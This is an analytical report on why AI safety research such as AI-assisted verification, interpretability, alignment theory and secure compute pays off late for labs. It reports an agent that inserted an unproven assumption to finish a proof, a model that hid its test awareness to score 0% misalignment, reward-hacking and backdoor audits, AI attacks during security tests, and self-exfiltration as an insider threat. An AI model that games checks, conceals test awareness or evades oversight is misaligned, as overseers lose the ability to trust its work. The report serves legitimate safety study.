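AI systems used to fail at most of the proofs that real projects need. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) lists earlier attempts to prove theorems from seL4, with success rates from about 6% to 27%. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) then gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole theorems and let it retry up to thirty times, with a proof assistant checking each attempt. The model proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time, where one hard theorem can take an expert days. It also proved all 217 theorems in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. However, people had already written the theorem statements, and the model may have seen published proofs in training.

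The xv6 project is better evidence because it started with an unverified kernel that nobody had designed with proofs in mind. Two people directing Claude agents built the framework and completed the proof in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines. If both worked full time, that is under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof.

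The two projects are not fully comparable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Iris and an existing model of the RISC-V processor that others had spent years developing, so part of their saving is the late payoff of earlier research. Their proof also doesn't show that the kernel always finishes the operations it starts, as seL4's proof does for system calls, but it does cover several processors running at once, which seL4's does not.

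Maintaining the proof also became faster. The pair updated it for 26 new versions of the kernel, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the specification had changed as well as the code.

Other measured savings vary widely. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the Lean proof assistant, reports that Ilya Sergey used AI to verify a safety checker for the Move programming language in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Philipp spent about six hours supervising agents to produce an encryption program that had taken a junior developer six weeks, and estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving. This estimate rests on a single comparison, and the proof rules out crashes and memory errors but does not show that the program encrypts correctly.

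In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 each. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports about $1.20 per goal for a different system on one benchmark. At that price, proving seL4's goals would cost $84,000 to $168,000, if they were no harder than the benchmark's.

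Frontier labs have begun to use the method on other people's software. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, under stated assumptions and input limits. Proofs this narrow can be useful within a product cycle.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Ma and colleagues attached formal specifications to 500 real software issues and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. It resolved 85% of the issues without a specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The usual fault was that a specification constrained only some of the required behaviour.

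Newer models may write better specifications, but training them to do so is difficult. *AuXSpec* (2026) explains that checking a specification against even one test case in Lean can require a separate proof, so developers cannot use ordinary tests as an easy-to-compute training signal.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble on a larger scale. Nobody has to read their 1.6 million lines of proof, because the proof assistant checks them. But the main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, in addition to the processor model, and a mistake in those definitions could make the theorem meaningless. At one stage their theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that every reboot restored the disk to its original contents. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Another agent could not prove one function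 correct because of a bug in a different function, so it added the missing fact as an assumption. An automatic report caught this. The agents were also poor at choosing abstractions, and several times the researchers threw away days of work and started again with a more precise goal.

A cipher with a published standard needs much less of this human effort than an operating system does, so AI should bring its payoff forward more. Suppose AI cut the wait for the slow project in the running example from eight years to two. With a 3% discount rate and a 20% displacement hazard, its payoff of 40 would be worth about 25 to the lab instead of 6.4. If the lab captured only a third of that value, the project would be worth 8.4 to it, less than the cost of 10. The lab would then fund the work only if AI also cut the cost by more than 16%, and these projects all reported much larger savings.

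## Why do interpretability and alignment theory pay off late?

A proof about the software around a model doesn't cover what the model itself computes. Interpretability researchers study that computation, and they have to discover structure that a programmer would have written down in ordinary software. They began with image models around 2014, and by 2025 Anthropic was using their tools to check new models before release. Alignment theory, the mathematical side of alignment research, takes longer to pay off and gives funders fewer results to judge along the way.

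### From activations to an explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in dozens of layers. At each layer it turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record all the activations, but can't tell what they mean from the numbers alone. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) reports that when Anthropic examined single neurons, the units that produce these numbers, some responded to one recognisable concept, but the vast majority responded to a jumble. The team's explanation was that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which is called superposition.

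The usual tool for separating the concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a list of thousands or millions. In symbols,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *x* is the recorded activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's pattern and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises errors in the sum and also penalises active features, so for any one token almost every *f* is zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People, or another AI model, label the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one most. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found that the standard penalty made autoencoders underestimate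 how active features were, and designed a version that avoids this.

Researchers then trace how features combine using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others as the model produced its answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

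Such a graph is a hypothesis until someone changes a feature and checks that the answer changes as predicted. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it got them all right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the fall to features for detecting harm, which interacted with refusal features to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

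That is good evidence about one behaviour in one small model. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, groups of features that work together as in the Dallas example. When he wrote, researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | Researchers find neurons for things like wheels and cars in image models, and trace connections between them |
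| 2021 | Anthropic works out basic mathematics for studying language models |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders separate features in a one-layer language model |
| 2024 | Anthropic finds more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic traces circuits in a commercial model and tries its tools in a blind audit |
| September 2025 | Anthropic uses interpretability in the pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
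| 2026 | Anthropic translates activations into English in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 |

Sparse autoencoders took about two years to get from a toy model to a practice audit, but some newer tools have moved faster. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had a more reliable version that others could download.

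### What the tools have found in audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known blind audit. The organisers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found this hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

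Questioning alone was therefore not enough for that team, but the exercise is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, and Amodei reports only that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline, and it takes far less compute than training a sparse autoencoder.

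The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger case because the problem was real and the ordinary tests had missed it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the audit approvingly. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, a technique called steering, and the rate rose to about 8%. Steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in real use, but it showed that the 0% was wrong.

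Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that steering, a simple technique, worked better in this case than more complex methods did. He took this as a reason to try the simplest tool first. For a funder, this means that the most useful result of 2025 depended less on the expensive part of the long research programme than the dates in the table might suggest.

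The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used a more elaborate tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One describes activations in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

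They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. That answers part of the objection to the 2025 exercise, where searching the data was the easier alternative.

Anthropic now also uses interpretability to investigate incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work on cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. Investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs alone might not reveal. All of this work pays off within a product cycle.

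### Probes beat sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe. To build a probe, researchers collect a model's activations on labelled harmful and harmless examples and fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. A probe takes very little compute to train or run.

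In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results for a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test, which included both jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team had expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

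Instead, linear probes did better and were nearly perfect, even on the harder test. A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the detector and the probe.

The autoencoders did help the team notice and remove accidental differences between its datasets, such as prompts ending in brackets. Removing these differences slightly favoured the probes, which might otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well, and that simple probes were also competitive on classification across many datasets.

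Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong claim. Even a perfect autoencoder, with every concept cleanly separated, might not make a better detector, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Marks also thought the result should lower people's estimate of interpretability in general, not only of autoencoders, since people can use a probe as a plain classifier without understanding the model. The DeepMind researchers replied that this experiment was not their only reason for changing course. They said autoencoders had also done poorly at other tasks and had succeeded mostly in narrow or contrived settings.

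Probes need labelled examples, and this limitation matters for slow research. Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model reports what it believes or what it expects its user to believe. When the two agree, the answers look the same, and it may be hard to collect examples that separate them. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases like this. A sympathiser with the DeepMind side asked whether such cases would arise if a lab put as much effort into building datasets as it puts into interpretability, and that question remains unsettled.

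A tool can also fall between the two extremes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in open models as detectors, without training or labels. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

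### How far ahead should interpretability aim?

Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of the ambitious view. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing faults such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a mature scan within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the mature scan could easily come too late. He proposed more research, and export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two that they could use for interpretability.

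Amodei also argues in the essay that interpretability has commercial value. Lenders, for example, may have to explain mortgage decisions, so a model whose reasoning they can inspect is worth more to them. He said Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from this, and invited competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. If customers do pay for explanations, a lab captures a larger share of the return and receives some of it early. But they would be paying for explanations of ordinary decisions, which a lab could provide without being able to detect a deceptive model.

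In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of models as its goal. It now judges methods by how they do on a proxy task, an objective test where results should improve if the team makes progress on its real goal. The team thought it had fooled itself in 2024 by chasing better scores for autoencoder accuracy and sparsity, because nobody knew how low the error had to be before the tool became useful. Newer models had also begun to show some of the behaviours that worried safety researchers, which gave the team real cases to work on. The team didn't rule out that near-complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and money.

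A separate objection is that interpretability may not be reliable enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that it is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its author once thought it was. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Amodei counted 30 million features found in a model that might contain a billion or more, or about 3%. A lab that wants to rule out deception has to worry about the features not yet found, while one investigating a particular incident may need only a handful of those already found.

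In a reply to the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo made the strongest case against judging research by its near-term usefulness. He argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both claims can be true, and a funder who believes both would put some money into each kind of research. Teams seeking breakthroughs still benefit from a proxy task, because without one they can spend years improving a metric that doesn't matter.

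By late 2026 Anthropic's own team had moved a long way towards DeepMind's position. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Amodei's target of 2027 is now between a few weeks and about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

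Competitive discounting would predict a shift like this. With the 3% discount rate and 20% displacement hazard used earlier, a result due in 6 to 18 months keeps 71% to 89% of its value to the lab, and one due in five to ten years keeps 10% to 32%. But Lindsey cites present dangers, not rivals, as the reasons, and a monopolist or a charity overseeing the same models might have made the same choice. The race may still matter indirectly. If it brings capable models sooner, researchers also have to investigate incidents sooner, and they can't spend that time on a complete theory of neural networks.

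The ambitious view has meanwhile revived elsewhere. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was largely a misreading of early evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, helped run an OpenAI project in 2023 that could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% had one main job and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would also still be far from knowing what billions of connections between neurons will do.

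According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right, full understanding may be closer than DeepMind's team concluded, and much of the money spent on sparse autoencoders went into a detour. Nobody deciding on that spending in 2023 could have sensibly estimated the probability of this, which was Nelson's later objection to treating research as a gamble with known odds.

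### Alignment theory

In the reply, Ngo also mourned the older ideal of understanding intelligence from first principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, pursued it under the name "agent foundations". According to Ngo, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others no longer think it plausible, though Ngo does.

One question in alignment theory is how to define an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that scores points only for finishing a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its designers give it equally many points for being switched off, it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new system it creates. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) worked through proposals of this kind and found none that met all its requirements.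 This negative result was useful because it ruled out an obvious solution before anyone relied on it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had more success with a different problem. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't describe someone who hasn't worked out the millionth digit of pi and is 10% sure that it is 7. The paper constructs a procedure that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and proves that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

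The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on formal explanations of what neural networks do. A proof about a large network may be impossibly long, so in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed looking for something weaker, a procedure that takes a list of arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. It would assume that things are unrelated unless given an argument that they are related. Suppose a disaster requires two internal conditions, and each holds for one input in a thousand. The first guess for both together is one in a million. If someone then shows that the first condition tends to cause the second, the guess goes up. A lab that tested 100 random inputs would probably see no disasters whether or not the conditions were related. The paper doesn't supply a general procedure and leaves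 open whether one exists.

Outsiders struggle to judge alignment theory, whatever its quality. A theorem can be correct and still describe an agent unlike any that a lab will build. The few people who can tell whether a definition captures the right idea mostly work on the same problems or have already given up on them. An interpretability team can turn down one feature and report that accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, but an unfinished theory of agency doesn't make any model even slightly safer.

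As an invented example, suppose a theory project costs 10, takes 15 years and needs four steps to succeed, from finding the right definition to producing a method that works on a frontier model. If each step has an even chance, the project has about a 6% chance of success. At a 3% discount rate, a patient funder should pay for it only if success would be worth at least 250. A lab with a 20% displacement hazard would need about 5,000, even if it captured all of the benefit, unless AI researchers could shorten the wait. Since ARC and MIRI publish their theory, a lab would capture very little of the benefit. Theory is cheap because it needs only a few salaries and little computing power. A funder could also limit the loss by stopping if the first step failed, but with theory it is often unclear whether a step has failed.

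ARC has tried to create an intermediate measure. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests ways to estimate how often a small model produces an output too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling, a task whose answer can be checked. Some methods used the statistics of the model's activations, an approach closer to ARC's theory. Others used importance sampling, which sampled inputs more likely to produce the output and then corrected for that bias. Both kinds did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

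## Why does secure compute pay off late?

Secure compute takes years to build because the strongest protections are built into a lab's chips, buildings and hiring, which it can't change quickly once it needs them. This work depends less on new discoveries than alignment theory does, and the lab keeps more of the benefit, since a stolen model can strengthen its rivals. But strict security also slows the lab's own researchers, and the attacks it prevents mostly go unseen.

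### What attackers could steal or alter

The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without its filters or monitoring.

Model weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice. Training code and research ideas are much smaller, and more employees need them. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some ideas, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

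Attackers might also alter a model instead of copying it. They could tamper with its training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone triggers it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to protect the integrity of models as well as their secrecy. The draft also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, but has no measures specific to that case yet.

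### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and described a security level that would probably stop each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
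| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
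| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a target based on expert judgment, and nobody has shown that a lab that met it would be safe from such an operation.

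A company can get much of SL1 from its cloud provider and ordinary security products, but SL5 would change how researchers work. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive models stay in "weight enclaves", sections of a network with no outside connection. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there, because every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs.

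The enclave's outgoing connection is also deliberately slow. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to transfer out. Legitimate transfers face the same limit, so staff would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

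### Chips, buildings, suppliers and staff

Chips have the least flexible schedule. After tapeout, when designers send the finished design to the factory, nobody can add circuits to it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so a lab has to ask for them while the vendor is still planning the chip. Software updates can fix some faults later, but they can't add a protected memory region that the circuits don't support.

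Suppose a vendor fixes each design two years before the chip ships and releases a new generation every two years. A lab that asks for a feature one month too late will get it two years later than it could have. The delay lowers the feature's value by about 6% for a funder with a 3% discount rate, and by about 37% for a lab that also faces the 20% displacement hazard used earlier. Meanwhile, the lab will buy chips without the feature, and it may keep using them for years.

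Data centres are hard to convert too. The draft borrows from US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Builders should include as much of this as possible in the original construction.

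Before installing the equipment, the lab has to check that nobody has tampered with it or substituted counterfeit parts. Its suppliers must pass the same security rules on to their subcontractors. The lab should also have more than one source for critical parts, but some of those parts may have only one supplier.

Vetting staff also takes time, and part of the process is outside the lab's control. Under the draft, only people in the strictest of five vetting tiers could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and even they would have to go in pairs. They would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the lab would interview them and their references. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against major states. A lab might need a classified government contract, or even a new law, to get the checks it wants.

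A lab can work on all of these at once, but RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. An attacker who can't break into the network may bribe an employee instead. Partial progress still helps, because measures that would not stop a state can stop criminals. But protection against the strongest attackers has to wait until the slowest part of the programme is finished.

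### Confidential computing

Labs can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. An intruder who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that ordinary software cannot read.
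2. When the chip starts, it makes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint with the key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The lab's server checks the attestation. If the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the server lets it have the key to the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights only in its protected memory, and encrypts any data before the rest of the machine can see it.

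RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. By March 2026 some commercial chips supported it, but not to the standard SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the machine's separate CPU to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial designs also don't aim to resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

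Even with better chips, an attacker might combine several approved programs to leak the weights. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has bugs, so confidential computing works best with formally verified software.

A lab may be able to solve part of this without waiting for new chips. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only a small set of programs that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This would need no help from the chip vendor but would complicate the lab's own engineering.

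### Checking how chips are used

Attestation could also help outsiders check how a lab uses its chips. If several labs agreed to limit the training of new models, each chip could sign a record of which programs it ran and for how long. An inspector could then compare the records with the agreed limit. In the race models described earlier, labs find restraint easier when they can tell whether a rival has broken an agreement, so such hardware could reduce the pressure to race as well as prevent theft.

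Checking how a lab uses its chips is harder than protecting weights from thieves, because a lab suspected of cheating owns the chips and can open them in private. Commercial confidential computing was not designed to withstand tampering by the owner, who could forge a chip's records after extracting its key. The inspector would also need a complete list of chips, since an undeclared chip would provide no records. The inspector would then need a way to tell training from ordinary use without seeing the lab's code. Older chips without the right features would remain in use for years after the first suitable ones went on sale.

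A narrower kind of verification already works on a lab's own systems. In 2026 Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that someone had secretly altered or replaced the model. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless error. The check gives Anthropic evidence about its own models, but a rival or government can't use it to learn what else the company is training.

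### What does the lab gain?

Competition gives a lab a reason to pay for security, because theft can help a rival overtake it. Suppose a lab faces a 20% yearly hazard of being displaced, and theft accounts for 2 percentage points of that. Preventing theft from the start would raise the lab's chance of lasting eight years from about 20% to 24%. If the protection took four years to build, the chance would rise only to 22%.

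A lab probably captures the largest share of the benefit when it protects against industrial spies, who threaten its own business. Its share is likely lower for protection against states, where much of the harm falls on the public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which costs the company nothing in peacetime. RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply with each security level, so a lab's share of the benefit probably shrinks as security gets more expensive.

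One lab's security also protects the public less if its rivals' models are easy to steal. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 50% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 75%. If one lab becomes perfectly secure, the chance falls to 50%, and if the other follows, it falls to zero. Securing the second lab therefore reduces the risk by twice as much as securing the first. Google DeepMind similarly says its own measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the company's policy.

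Managers also struggle to tell whether security spending is working. If a lab knows of no theft, its defences may have worked, nobody capable may have tried, or a thief may have succeeded unnoticed. RAND reports that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Labs can get an interim measure by hiring people to simulate attacks, but Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques.

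The drawbacks of strict security are easier to see. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If strict security slowed a lab's research by a hypothetical 10%, the lab would take 20 months to finish Gan's 18-month race, and the two-month delay would reduce its expected payoff by about 5%.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. A lab would spend money early on chips and buildings, which take a long time to prepare, but accept most of the restrictions that slow its researchers only when it needed them. The plan fails if the lab decides too late, because stricter rules cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

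### How close is the fifth level?

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, describes SL5 facilities for inference (running a trained model) that builders could construct now with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research lab that constantly changes its training software would find those restrictions much harder to accept.

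Cost is another obstacle. Nevo estimated in 2025 that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought even one highly secure AI data centre was unlikely without US government support.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, includes a small-scale trial of how extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, would affect its work. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due in May 2026. Anthropic postponed it to September so that staff could work on a broad set of nearer-term security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. The company also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

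This was a choice between two kinds of security work, so it is weak evidence of competitive discounting. But it resembles the earlier example in which a quick project outranked a slow one that was still worth doing. Anthropic did continue the slow project. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would fall, though it gave no figure and had postponed the physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

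Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027. If it happens then, protection that arrives in 2028 or 2029 would come too late for the first models capable of automating the research, though it could still protect their successors.

### Which promises have labs changed?

Anthropic has weakened its security commitments in some respects. In May 2025, the month it activated its current safeguards, known as ASL-3, the company exempted those safeguards from having to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously the exemption had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly change the risks that ASL-3 addresses.

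Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it could not protect more dangerous models against state-backed theft. The new version keeps the ASL-3 protections and recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that level alone. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

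Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gives a more detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences that could stop state attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. The earlier push for ASL-3 had created urgency across the company, but the next target seemed "daunting and abstract", and the urgency disappeared.

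That is unusually direct testimony that competition affected a safety investment with late benefits, though it comes from someone defending the decision. Karnofsky had reasons besides competition. He had come to doubt that protecting weights was the best use of security staff, and he worried that the focus on it had left many ordinary weaknesses unfixed.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments, but note that it did not lower any existing protections. They disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively, partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse.

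Google DeepMind, by contrast, strengthened its security standard. Nevo had criticised its 2025 plan to apply only SL2 protection to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In April 2026 the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new policy.

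Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Hardware that reliably showed how rivals used their chips could supply part of that information, but no such system is ready.

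## Should slow research start now or wait for AI researchers?

If AI will soon do research faster and more cheaply, money spent on slow safety research will buy more in a few years than it does today. But a result can't protect people until it exists, so waiting also leaves them without that protection for longer.

The slow project from the earlier examples costs 10 and yields 40 after eight years. If AI researchers could do the same work for 2, starting in two years and taking another two, a funder who waits would have the result in year four. At a 3% discount rate, waiting is worth about 33.6 today after costs, compared with 21.5 for starting now. Waiting also seems low-risk. If the AI researchers never arrive and the funder starts the original project two years late, the loss is only about 1.3.

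This calculation misleadingly suggests that waiting loses almost nothing. It counts the full 40 even if the result arrives too late to prevent the danger. It also assumes that AI researchers would work on the right problem and that people could trust their findings.

### Ord on early and late work

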